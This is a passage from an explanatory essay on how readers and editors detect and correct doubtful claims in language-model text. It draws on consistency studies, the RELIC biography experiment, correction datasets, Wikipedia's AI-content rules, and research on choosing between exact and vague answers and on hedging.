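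In one medical example, a pregnant woman needs treatment for suspected Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the answer options were reordered. Another kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. Comparing each model's answers would have alerted a reader to a problem with the first model but not the second.

The most discouraging results come from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Ding analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, which 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected from GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. A smaller experiment with Claude models followed. The table shows how often the most common answer to a science question was wrong, first for all questions and then for only those where at least 80% of a model's samples agreed.

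| Model | Wrong, all questions | Wrong, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 36% |

Sonnet 4.6 was much less likely to be wrong when it strongly agreed with itself, but strong self-agreement hardly changed the odds of an error for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 agreed with themselves on most questions, whether they were right or wrong, so their agreement was little help in judging which answers to trust.

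These numbers probably overstate the danger for ordinary text. The questions were hard and had only four options, so wrong answers could easily coincide. Ding also found that models tended to avoid option D whatever it contained. Some of the official answers seem to be wrong too, which may help explain why models this recent scored so poorly. In a biography, a wrong birth year could be any of many years, so agreement on one year is stronger evidence that the year is right. Bouchard and colleagues' results are the better guide for checking prose.

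One RELIC participant wanted to compare answers from different models instead, which should help if the models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 science questions they both got wrong, about twice as often as chance would predict.

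The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the other model answered correctly, while Ding looked only at questions that both had answered wrongly. A second model can therefore expose many errors that further samples from the first would miss.

### Fitting the context

Five of the ten RELIC participants judged claims partly by whether they fit the rest of the biography. One accepted 1936 as Featherstone's birth year because his age at the main events of his career then "totally makes sense". This check can rule out a date that would have made him a designer as a young child, but it does little to show that a date is correct. Any birth year within a decade or so would probably have passed too, and fluent inventions usually fit the text around them.

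Neither the text around a claim nor the model's explanation of it is independent evidence, because the same model wrote them. Two participants reasoned that Featherstone must have created the flamingo because the biography mentioned it several times. David noticed that a single sample gave Worcester as the birthplace, and that a school's name also included Worcester. He thought this made Worcester more likely. It might, but a model that associates Featherstone with Worcester could produce both details even if neither is true.

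A poor fit is therefore a much better reason to reject a claim than a good fit is to keep it.

### How readers respond to conflicting answers

A larger experiment tested what people do when a model's answers conflict. Lee and colleagues asked 252 people in Britain and the United States which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave an answer, then read one, two or three AI-generated passages and answered three questions about the content. They could not search for information.

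Every passage named either the United Kingdom, which was correct, or Germany. Lee and colleagues made the passages for each answer by paraphrasing a single original, so three passages naming Germany contained no more evidence than one. The table shows how many people switched from their first answer to the one in the passages, or in two out of three of them.

| What people read | First answer wrong, passages right | First answer right, passages wrong |
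|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 | 18 of 19 |
| Two passages against one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When the passages agreed, people almost always followed them, whether this corrected their answer or made it wrong. People were more independent when one of the three passages disagreed with the other two, but most who had started with the right answer still gave it up if the majority was wrong. One participant felt confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Others chose the passage that seemed "more logical" or "fluent". The groups were small and the experiment used only one question, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

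Conflicting passages also lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability. They improved scores on the three questions once Lee and colleagues controlled for other factors, such as how many passages were correct. One participant said that the differences between passages "forced me to stop and consider the information".

People who read two passages showed this improvement, but those who read three did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were too many to compare carefully, so people skimmed them and accepted the majority answer. They recommend showing two answers when a model is often wrong, and one when it is right more than 90% of the time. When two answers conflict, there is no majority to follow, though outside the experiment a reader could also look up the correct answer.

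## How people correct a doubtful claim

The ten people who checked Don Featherstone's biography with RELIC could also rewrite it. Whenever they changed a claim, the tool compared the new wording with the other samples and updated its counts. Cheng and colleagues saw all ten edit the text more than once and compare the counts before and after.

One participant said they handled most unsupported claims by first trying alternatives from other samples, such as a different year, and deleting the claim only if none worked. Trying the alternatives first made them more confident about the deletions.

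Some participants instead made a doubtful claim vaguer on purpose, which Cheng and colleagues had not expected. They call this blurring, and it is a clear case of coarsening. One participant noticed that the samples gave different dates for Featherstone's entry into the National Inventors Hall of Fame, all after 2000, and changed "2007" to "2000s". Two others shortened his birthplace from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" because the other places in the samples were all in that state.

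The examples come from only two or three people (Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the same person changed both the year and the birthplace). The examples show that people sometimes make a claim less specific without being told to, but not how often.

RELIC also made it unusually easy to replace a doubtful claim with a vaguer one, because it showed users the alternative answers. A reader who sees only "Leominster" cannot tell that the likely alternatives are all in Massachusetts. The vaguer claim also scores better, since a sample that gives Worcester, Massachusetts contradicts "Leominster" but supports "Massachusetts". RELIC shows contradiction in orange and support in blue, and one participant "felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue". Users who edit until the bars are blue will tend to end up with vaguer text, even if they would not have written it that way elsewhere.

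The participant who wrote "2000s" seems to have seen this as giving up detail for greater confidence. They wanted the tool to offer a choice between a long, detailed answer that might be wrong and a shorter one for which the model's confidence was very high.

### One biography, edit by edit

Cheng and colleagues describe the whole session of David, one of the ten participants. In their account, he looks up Featherstone for an essay on funny sculpture. They made up that reason, but his edits and comments are real. The table lists his decisions in order.

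| Claim in the draft | What the other samples contained | What David did |
|---|---|---|
| Featherstone was born in 1936 | Over half agreed, and the rest ranged from 1920 to 1933 | Kept it |
| He is best known for the pink plastic flamingo | All the answers named the flamingo | Kept it |
| He was born in Leominster, Massachusetts | Strong support, but one sample gave Worcester | Shortened it to "Massachusetts" |
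| He went to a particular school | No clear answer | Deleted it |
| Something happened "in 1956" | Too little support | Deleted the year |
| He succeeded "after much trial and error" | No support | Kept it |
| He entered the Hall of Fame "in 2007" | Too little support | Deleted the year |
| The last sentence of the biography | Too little support | Deleted it |

David deleted four claims and made one less specific. He never replaced a fact with a different one or added a hedge such as "probably", and Cheng and colleagues do not mention any other participant hedging. The lack of hedging may be another effect of the tool, because adding "probably" to "born in 1936" would not obviously make more samples agree with it.

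The samples only partly explain what he did. Most of them supported Leominster, but one mention of Worcester and the confusion over the school were enough to make him doubt it. Yet he had just accepted 1936, even though the samples disagreed more about it. He was also stricter about "in 1956" than about "after much trial and error", which made sense to him. 19 of the 20 samples supported the other two claims in the sentence about trial and error, which may have made the whole sentence look safe. "Much trial and error" also describes almost any invention, so it is hard to doubt and tells the reader very little about this one.

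David and another participant both doubted the year 2007. David's version gave no date for the Hall of Fame, while the other participant wrote "2000s", so the evidence alone did not determine how they corrected the claim.

By the end, David was satisfied with what remained and confident in it, but that does not show that his edits made the biography more accurate. He and the others did not need the biography for anything, so they lost nothing by deleting a detail. Someone writing a real article about Featherstone might have looked up the year instead.

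### What larger sets of edits show

Researchers have collected many more human corrections than Cheng and colleagues observed, mostly to train or test software. The largest set here is DeFacto, from *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022). PEGASUS, a summarising program that predates ChatGPT, wrote the set's 2,561 short summaries of news articles. Paid crowd workers compared each summary with its article, explained any error, wrote instructions for correcting it and made the correction. They found errors in 1,821 summaries (71%) and needed an average of 1.52 instructions to correct one.

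The workers had to write their instructions by filling in templates. Five templates covered removing, adding, replacing or modifying information and rewriting the whole summary, and a sixth covered anything else. The workers most often removed or replaced information, though Liu and colleagues don't give percentages in their discussion of this. The workers seem to have cut more than they added. On average, an article was 17.8 times as long as the original summary and 20.6 times as long as the edited one, which makes the edited summaries roughly 13% shorter.

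The workers' choice of operation depended on the kind of error. They found information that was not in the article in 58.8% of all the summaries, and found that the program had misread the article in 22.0%. Some summaries had both problems. Liu and colleagues link information from outside the article with removal in a chart caption and one passage, but with replacement in another sentence. Removal is much more plausible, because workers could not find the correct version of a detail in an article that never mentions it.

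The mix of corrections in DeFacto therefore partly reflects the task. Workers could use only the article as evidence, so they could not search elsewhere for the right answer and insert it. Their instructions were to make only necessary changes, which favours deleting a few words over rewriting a sentence. The templates also mentioned "remove" and "replace", but none mentioned making a claim less specific.

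Workers did so anyway, at least occasionally. One summary said that two rugby players had joined "England's Six Nations training squad". The article did not name the squad, so a worker shortened this to "England's training squad". The worker kept the claim in a broader form, as with the one about Featherstone's birthplace, but the instruction began with "Remove", so anyone counting the instructions would record a deletion.

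"Replace" is just as broad. Another worker changed "a Wirral biscuit factory" to "a Moreton biscuit factory" because the article named Moreton. Moreton is in Wirral, so the original was right and the change only made it more precise. Other replacements corrected a conflict with the article, such as one that changed a Crown Court to a Youth Court. A count of replacements therefore includes both changes that make a claim more specific and changes that correct it.

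The same focus on the article led workers to remove true information. One summary mentioned a BBC scene of an iguana fleeing from snakes and correctly said it came from *Planet Earth II*. The article did not name the series, so the worker deleted the name.

Different workers would probably have produced somewhat different counts. Liu and colleagues had two more people annotate 100 of the summaries, and the agreement score for whether a summary contained an error was 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. When *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reused the collection, new annotators found vague or merged explanations and numerous inconsistencies that the original workers had missed. A complete correction would therefore have needed more than 1.52 instructions per summary.

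Wang and colleagues used more familiar material, ChatGPT's answers, and more expert editors. Ten people, from master's students to professors, checked the 661 factual claims in Factcheck-Bench. They judged 159 false and could not decide whether another 30 were true. The editing rules allowed only deletion and replacement, and required the editors to preserve the original intent and style.

Wang and colleagues count deleted sentences but do not divide the other corrections into types. The editors deleted 12 entirely hallucinated sentences, which would contain roughly 26 of the 159 false claims at the average of about two claims per sentence. Most of the other false claims must have been in sentences that the editors kept in some form, either replacing the wrong part or cutting it out. Deleting whole sentences was therefore the exception, as one would expect, since the editors had to preserve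 the text and could search the web for the right answer.

However, their edited answers differed from the originals by 0.35 on a scale where 0 means identical, so the corrections were not especially light. Wang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the corrected claims and asked them to revise the same answers. ChatGPT's versions differed from the originals by about 0.21 and GPT-4's by about 0.28. Six raters then chose the revision they liked best for each answer, and GPT-4's won 43 of 66 votes, although GPT-4 had changed more of the text than ChatGPT had. The raters put accuracy first, so they may have preferred GPT-4's versions for containing fewer errors rather than for their wording.

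In a more recent study, *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit four AI drafts each of personal texts, such as wedding vows and letters of condolence, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, or roughly 100 of 324. One changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Participants had supplied the details for the drafts themselves, so, unlike David with Featherstone, they already knew the right answer and didn't have to look anything up.

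These drafts also show how hard it can be to recognise coarsening in a finished text. One participant changed "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". This removed a claim about the man's generosity, but the participant probably made the change because the phrase sounded overblown. Baumler and colleagues list it among edits that removed flowery language. Nobody can be sure, without asking the editor, whether they chose a vaguer phrase because they doubted the claim or because they disliked the wording.

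| Collection | Editors | What they had to do | What it shows about types of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 10 users of RELIC | Check and edit a biography | Examples of deletion and coarsening, without totals |
| Liu and colleagues | Crowd workers | Make minimal corrections, using templates | Removal and replacement were most frequent |
| Wang and colleagues | 10 students and academics | Delete or replace, preserving the style | 16 deleted sentences, with other corrections not sorted |
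| Baumler and colleagues | 81 online participants | Make drafts sound like their own writing | Factual corrections in about 31% of drafts, not sorted |

None of these collections has a separate count of coarsening or any count of hedging, so the share of doubtful claims that people soften is unknown. DeFacto is public and contains each summary before and after editing, so it would not be hard to record whether each disputed detail was removed, changed or made broader. The results would still describe only crowd workers with a template and an article in front of them, not people correcting text for their own use.

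### Wikipedia's decision to remove AI text

A publisher can also handle doubtful claims with a general rule. Wikipedia's volunteers have decided that much AI-written text should be removed without anyone first checking each claim.

In August 2025, editors of the English-language Wikipedia gave administrators the power to delete certain AI-generated articles quickly, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that these deletions skip the usual week of discussion. An article qualifies if it contains leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or cites papers that do not exist or have nothing to do with the subject. Stylistic signs, such as overuse of "moreover", do not justify deletion on their own, according to *How Wikipedia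 is fighting AI slop content*.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported. The earlier guideline had prohibited only new articles written from scratch. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the two exceptions, which let editors use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and to translate articles from other languages. The guideline includes a warning that even in copyediting, a model can change the meaning of a sentence so that the cited sources no longer support it.

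Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content lets editors undo a person's changes to existing articles without reviewing them, once editors have established that the person has a history of adding AI text. Editors can also propose an article for deletion if that person is its only significant author. An administrator deletes it after five days if nobody has removed the proposal and the case meets the conditions. The contributions must match the timing and pattern of edits that were very probably AI-generated, and whoever removes them should link to a discussion that justifies the removal.

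Anyone may restore the deleted text, but they must take responsibility for it by reviewing all of the content and its sources. This can include checking that each source is reliable and supports the text, and rewriting passages if necessary. People therefore check a claim before restoring it rather than before deleting it, if they check it at all.

Editors give two main reasons for these rules. The first, stated in Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, is that AI text often breaks the site's content policies. The second is that a model can produce bogus text far faster than volunteers can check it. Wikipedia's essay on large language models argues that contributors should put in enough effort that others don't have to "clean up after them". In IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI*, Ellia Lebleu, a founder of a volunteer project that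 cleans up AI text, gives the example of an editor who creates five articles of several thousand words each within five minutes, which gives others reason to suspect AI. Checking 100 claims from such a batch would take more than eight hours at the pace of HalluHard's student checkers.

Better models have not necessarily made this work easier. Lebleu told interviewers that invented references are now much rarer, but that citations that do not support the text are "extremely commonplace". A checker can expose an invented reference with a quick search, but has to read a real source to find out whether it supports the claim. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an article about a beetle species that cited real German and French sources. Neither supported the text, and the French one was about a different organism.

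Volunteers still repair some articles. According to 林, they look for suspicious sentences, compare them with the cited sources and check what else the same author has added. They then correct or delete the text, or refer the case to other editors. A high score from AI-detection software is not a valid ground for speedy deletion, partly because the software makes mistakes and people can write like a model.

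In a similar decision, contributors to French Wikipedia banned AI-written articles in September 2026, with 92% of 113 voters in favour, according to KultureGeek's *Wikipédia en français interdit désormais l'IA générative pour rédiger des articles*. Their reasons included the burden on volunteers, who had to verify, correct or delete text that looked more reliable than it was.

Mass removal can also remove useful and correct text. Bluewin's *Über 150 Artikel in einer Nacht gelöscht* reports that on 26 June 2026, an administrator of the German-language Wikipedia deleted more than 150 articles in just over an hour, without a public discussion. Most came from a single user, who had created 377 articles with ChatGPT. The reason given was almost always "AI-generated text", which concerns an article's origin and not its accuracy. One of the deleted articles was about the Venezuelan gang Tren de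 Aragua, whose leader the American military had killed earlier that month, so readers who wanted background at the end of June found no article. Volunteers have since rewritten it and some of the others.

Wikipedia has better reasons to accept such losses than someone correcting a single draft. Many of its readers may never open a source, and people keep adding text they have not checked. Readers can at least see that an article is missing, and another volunteer can write it again. An author with one doubtful sentence can check it with much less work than Wikipedia needs to check hundreds of articles, and usually wants to keep the rest of the draft.

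It is harder to tell whether the rules have reduced the amount of AI text. Lebleu said detection software flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15% or 16% in early 2026. She said the drop could mean that the rules are working or that newer models are getting past the software more often.

People can also lose work they wrote themselves. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article that was mostly their own. They describe trying to get this put right as "bruising" and say that two formal complaints got nowhere. This is one person's account of a dispute that was still going on, so it isn't evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The presumptive removal guideline offers some protection by requiring evidence of a pattern and letting anyone restore the text. But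 an author whose work is removed by mistake must review every source to get it back, which the guideline doesn't require of the person who removed it.

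## When a vaguer claim is better than a deletion

An editor who doubts that Don Featherstone entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2007 can write "the 2000s", as one RELIC participant did, or leave the date out, as David did. Whether the vaguer date is worth keeping depends on how likely it is to be true, and how much it would help readers if true and harm them if false. Psychologists studied this choice long before language models existed, mostly by asking people for dates, distances and other quantities.

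### Why people prefer narrow answers

A broad answer is more likely to be right than a narrow one, but less informative. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In three studies, they asked people to rank estimates by preference. The rankings fitted a model that adds the two qualities together, so an estimate's strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

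In one question reported in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997), participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. 90% preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the right number.

To explain this, they measure error relative to the precision claimed. They divide the distance between the middle of the range and the true answer, 159, by the width of the range. This gives 14/10, or 1.4, for "140–150" and 16/250, or about 0.06, for "50–300". The broad range is far more accurate by this measure, so people must have liked the narrow one for being informative. The measure also penalises false precision. "120–140" and "130–132" are almost equally far from 159, but the first misses by about one and a half times its width and the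 second by 14 times.

This doesn't mean that readers are happy with false claims in general. A range that ends at 150 is close to 159, and a near miss is often good enough for a quantity, but a wrong birthplace or court is seldom close enough to be useful. The participants also knew the right answer and could see how small the error was, unlike readers of an unchecked text.

People who produce estimates favour narrow ranges too. For their 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster gave three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group picked a range from scales of varying fineness, as if answering a friend in casual conversation. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. Another group gave a best guess with a margin of error, and the resulting ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. The third group had to give ranges they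 were 95% sure of, but these contained the truth only 43% of the time and were not significantly wider than the other groups' ranges. The typical member of this group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to be right 95% of the time.

Yaniv and Foster suggest a social reason. Listeners can tell at once whether an answer is informative, but usually find out only later whether it is accurate, so a narrow answer earns credit sooner. The same applies to editors, since a reader will quickly see that "in the twentieth century" is unhelpful but may never notice a wrong year.

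In the five experiments of *Inferring accuracy for judges and items*, people who gave narrower ranges were right less often than those who gave broader ones, so a narrow answer is not a sign that the person giving it knows more.

### How people choose between exact and vague answers

A person answering from memory can also say nothing. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) built on earlier experiments in which Koriat and Goldsmith let some people skip questions. Those people got a larger share of their answers right than people who had to answer everything, but they gave fewer correct answers in total. When the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a right one, people skipped even more questions, which further raised their accuracy and again reduced the number of correct answers.

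Goldsmith and colleagues then studied how exact people choose to be. They wrote 40 questions and asked students for an exact and a vague answer to each, such as a 2-year range and a 10-year range for the year the Berlin Wall fell. In the first experiment, 40 students then imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of their two answers to give. They chose the exact one for 41% of the questions.

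| Answer the students chose to give | Exact version correct | Vague version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (41% of questions) | 50% | 88% |
| Vague (59% of questions) | 21% | 67% |

The students mostly chose the vague answer when the exact one was likely to be wrong. Overall, 59% of the answers they chose were correct, compared with 32% if they had always chosen the exact answer and 75% if they had always chosen the vague one.

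In the second experiment, 32 students also estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their choice between the exact and vague answers depended mainly on their confidence in the exact one. Goldsmith and colleagues call this satisficing, which here means giving the exact answer if confidence in it passes some threshold and the vague answer otherwise. The rule is easy to follow, but it can lead people to give a vague answer that is probably wrong too.

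The students were also overconfident, especially about exact answers. On average they gave their exact answers a 45% chance of being right, but only 28% were. They gave their vague answers a 71% chance, and 65% were right. When students were equally confident in an exact answer and a vague one, the vague one was right about 26 percentage points more often. They seem to have underestimated how much safer a vague answer is, which would have tempted them to give exact answers too often.

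In the third experiment, 32 students lost one shekel for each wrong answer and earned one for each correct vague answer. A correct exact answer earned two shekels on half the questions and five on the rest. The students gave exact answers to 19% of the two-shekel questions and 29% of the five-shekel ones. They needed to be about 74% confident to give an exact answer for two shekels, and about 58% for five. They earned 14.6 shekels on average, compared with the 9.3 they would have earned by always being vague and the 3.5 by always being exact.

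The students still didn't respond enough to the higher reward. On a five-shekel question, the exact answer pays more on average whenever it is more than a third as likely to be right as the vague one. When Goldsmith and colleagues fitted such a rule to the students' choices, the students seemed to choose the exact answer only when it was more than two-thirds as likely to be right. But the rule fitted poorly, predicting 76% of their choices, while the simple confidence threshold predicted about 90%. So even with the payoffs printed in front of them, the students did not choose by comparing the two answers' expected payoffs.

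None of these students could decline to answer. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, consider people who know so little that only an absurdly broad answer would be safe. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White and the Seven Dwarfs* came out might have to say "between 1880 and 1970" to be reasonably sure, and few people would say that in conversation. Ackerman and Goldsmith therefore propose that people want an answer to be informative enough as well as likely enough to be correct. In their experiments, people with little knowledge often gave an answer they were not confident about instead of a uselessly broad one. They could avoid this choice when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

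An editor can avoid a possible error by deleting a claim or by making it vaguer. The vaguer claim is better when the editor doubts a detail but knows enough to write a broader version that is both safe and worth reading.

These experiments are only a rough guide to editing. The participants recalled numbers from memory, whereas an editor can look at evidence. Goldsmith and colleagues also say that researchers still need to test whether people choose vague words, such as "reddish" instead of "red", in the same way as they choose ranges.

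### Working out the choice

We can compare the options by giving each outcome an invented score for its value to the reader. A true exact claim scores 3, a true vague claim 1, a deletion 0, and a false claim of either kind −4.

An exact claim with probability *p* of being true has an expected score of 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 7*p* − 4. A vague claim with probability *q* of being true has an expected score of *q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 4.

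An editor who thinks that "2007" is 50% likely to be right and "the 2000s" 90% likely gets these results:

| Option | Chance of being true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| "in 2007" | 50% | −0.5 |
| "in the 2000s" | 90% | +0.5 |
| Delete the claim | – | 0 |

Softening is the best choice here. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the event never happened. A vaguer date doesn't reduce that risk, so "in the 2000s" is at most 70% likely to be true and scores at most −0.5. The exact year is no more likely to be right than before, so deletion becomes the best choice.

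A vague claim is better than deletion when 5*q* − 4 is above zero, so *q* must be above 80%. An exact claim is better than deletion when *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%. The vague claim needs a higher probability because it earns a smaller reward if right but the same penalty if wrong. An editor might mistakenly accept a vague claim on weaker evidence because it seems harmless.

To choose between the two versions, the editor compares 7*p* with 5*q*, where *p* is the chance that the exact claim is true and *q* is the chance that the vague one is. If the vague claim is 90% likely to be true, the exact one is better only if it is more than 64% likely to be true.

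The thresholds rise with the penalty for an error. If a false claim loses *c* points, an exact claim is better than deletion when its probability of being true is above *c*/(3 + *c*), and a vague claim is better when its probability is above *c*/(1 + *c*).

| Cost of a false claim | Exact claim beats deletion above | Vague claim beats deletion above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 57% | 80% |
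| 9 | 75% | 90% |
| 19 | 86% | 95% |

A penalty of 1 point for a false claim might suit private notes, while a penalty of 19 might suit a court filing. A false vague claim also sometimes does less damage than a false exact one. If a true claim earns 1 point and the penalty for a false vague claim is 2 points instead of 4, keeping the vague claim is better than deleting it when it is more than 67% likely to be true.

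Goldsmith and colleagues' first 40 students were right 50% of the time when they chose to give an exact answer. Under the original scores, those answers would average −0.5, while vague versions of them would average +0.4. When the students chose to give a vague answer, they were right 67% of the time and would average −0.65, which is worse than giving no answer. Under these scores, the students should have made their exact answers vaguer and withheld their vague ones.

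They did not face these stakes and could not withhold anything, so this is no criticism of them. But an editor could easily make the same mistake by keeping the claims that seem fairly safe and softening the ones that seem worst. Softening does more good among the fairly safe claims, while the worst ones usually need a proper check or a deletion.

The other difficulty is estimating *q*. Yaniv and Foster's participants were told to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer, but the ranges contained it only 43% of the time. A claim with a 43% chance of being right would score −1.85. An editor who relies on intuition to make a claim vaguer should therefore make it vaguer than seems natural, or find evidence that rules out the alternatives.

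Looking up the answer is often better than softening or deleting the claim. If a search is sure to find the correct year, searching is worth 3 points minus the effort. Softening is worth 0.5 points in the first example, so searching is better there if the effort counts for less than 2.5 points.

### Were the Featherstone edits right?

Featherstone's life is well documented, so we can check the main edits that Cheng and colleagues' participants made to his biography. The table compares them with his Wikipedia article.

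| Edit | What the biography gives | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Kept 1936 as his birth year | 25 January 1936 | Kept a true claim |
| Changed "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts" | Worcester, Massachusetts | Made a false claim true |
| Deleted "in 1956" | He sculpted the flamingo in 1957 | Removed an error, if the year referred to the flamingo |
| Changed "2007" to "2000s", or deleted the year | No mention of the Hall of Fame | Left the induction in place |

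Softening Featherstone's birthplace from "Leominster" to "Massachusetts" improved the claim. Only one sample gave the correct answer, Worcester. The model may have associated him with Leominster because Union Products made the flamingos there. On the scoring above, "Leominster" would score −4, "Massachusetts" scores 1, and "Worcester" would have scored 3. Anyone could have found the correct answer in his biography.

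David might have done better to replace "1956" with a vaguer date than to delete it. If 1956 was meant as the flamingo's date, it was only one year off, and "in the 1950s" would have been true. Deleting the date was safe, but it left the reader without even an approximate one.

The Hall of Fame edits are more worrying. Both participants left in the statement that Featherstone had joined the Hall, but his biography mentions no such honour. Wikipedia's list of inductees does not include him in the 2000s or in any other year from 1973 to 2025.

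That is strong evidence against the claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false, because a volunteer-edited list can have gaps and this one has no entries for 2021. A checker could settle the question on the Hall's own website. The biography records that Featherstone won an Ig Nobel Prize, a humorous award, for the flamingo in 1996, so the model may have replaced that award with a more prestigious one.

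If the induction never happened, the claim is equally false with "in 2007", "in the 2000s" or no date, and the reader loses 4 points in each case. Only deleting the whole claim would have helped. This is like the 30% case from the worked example, except that the chance that the event never happened looks far higher than 30% here.

RELIC made the mistake easy to miss because the disagreement over dates drew attention to the year, while every sample that gave a date implied that the induction had happened. Changing a detail cannot make a claim more likely to be true than the rest of the claim is. An editor who finds a disputed date should therefore first check that the event took place.

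### Software that softens claims

Software can make the same choice automatically. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a method that drops or weakens claims until the text reaches a target accuracy. Someone might ask, for instance, that 90% of answers contain no false claims. In its simpler form, which only drops claims, the method works as follows:

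1. People check the claims in a set of answers, and a program gives each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how many other samples support it.
2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim.
3. It sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough for 90% of answers. With 100 checked answers, it takes the 91st from the bottom.
4. In new answers, it drops every claim that scores below that cut-off.

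The extra place in step 3 (91st instead of 90th) accounts for the limited number of checked answers. The guarantee holds on average over new questions that resemble the checked ones, so any particular answer may be less than 90% likely to be correct. The guarantee may fail if someone calibrates the method on biographies and uses it on legal advice.

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 make a claim less specific until it seems likely enough to be true, instead of deleting it. Suppose a program's confidence in Featherstone's birthplace is 60% for "Leominster, Massachusetts", 93% for "Massachusetts" and 99% for "the United States", and the cut-off is 90%. A program that can only delete claims would remove the birthplace, while one that can make them less specific would write "Massachusetts", as the two participants did.

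A program that stops at the first version above the cut-off behaves much like the satisficing people in Goldsmith and colleagues' experiments. It also has the weakness that Ackerman and Goldsmith identified. If even "Massachusetts" fell below the cut-off, the program would write that Featherstone came from the United States, which is safe but tells the reader little. A second limit, on how vague a claim may become, would let the program delete the claim instead.

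If they estimated confidence by comparing samples, both kinds of program would probably keep the Hall of Fame induction. One would drop the disputed year and the other would broaden it. A target accuracy of 90% also applies equally to all claims, whereas an editor can demand more certainty about a drug dose than about a hobby.

### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge such as "probably in 2007" helps only if it makes readers more careful about wrong claims without putting them off correct ones.

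Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 adults in Britain, using a puzzle rather than factual prose. In recorded conversations, a person who could see the finished pattern told an AI model, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. The model could see the 24 available pieces but not the pattern, and the person could not see what the model had placed. An instruction such as "the pink piece" could easily fit more than one piece. In the excerpts the study used, the model chose the right piece only about 36% of the time.

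Participants took the person's role and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. Different groups saw different versions of the model's messages.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
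| The description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Well-placed hedges helped people reject wrong moves. People who saw these moves described without a hedge accepted 59% of them, while those who saw the same moves with a hedge still accepted 34%. Acceptance of correct moves hardly changed.

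Poelitz and colleagues could place these hedges accurately because they already knew which moves were wrong. An editor who knew that would correct the text instead. The fourth row of the table shows a more realistic test, in which the researchers added a hedge whenever the model's own stated beliefs were spread over many pieces. This put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. People accepted the hedged wrong moves 41% of the time, compared with 57% without hedges, a difference that could be due to chance. They accepted the hedged correct moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% without hedges. Poelitz and colleagues did not test the second difference for significance, so its size is uncertain.

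Taken at face value, these figures mean the hedges did about as much harm as good. Because of the hedges, a reader who judged all 42 hedged moves would have accepted about five fewer wrong moves and about five fewer correct ones.

A hedge on one claim might also make the claims around it look safer. When the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty, readers accepted unhedged errors slightly more often than when there were no hedges at all (62% versus 56%). But when the researchers placed the hedges, readers accepted unhedged errors less often (37% versus 51%). The experiment therefore leaves open whether readers take the absence of a hedge as reassurance.

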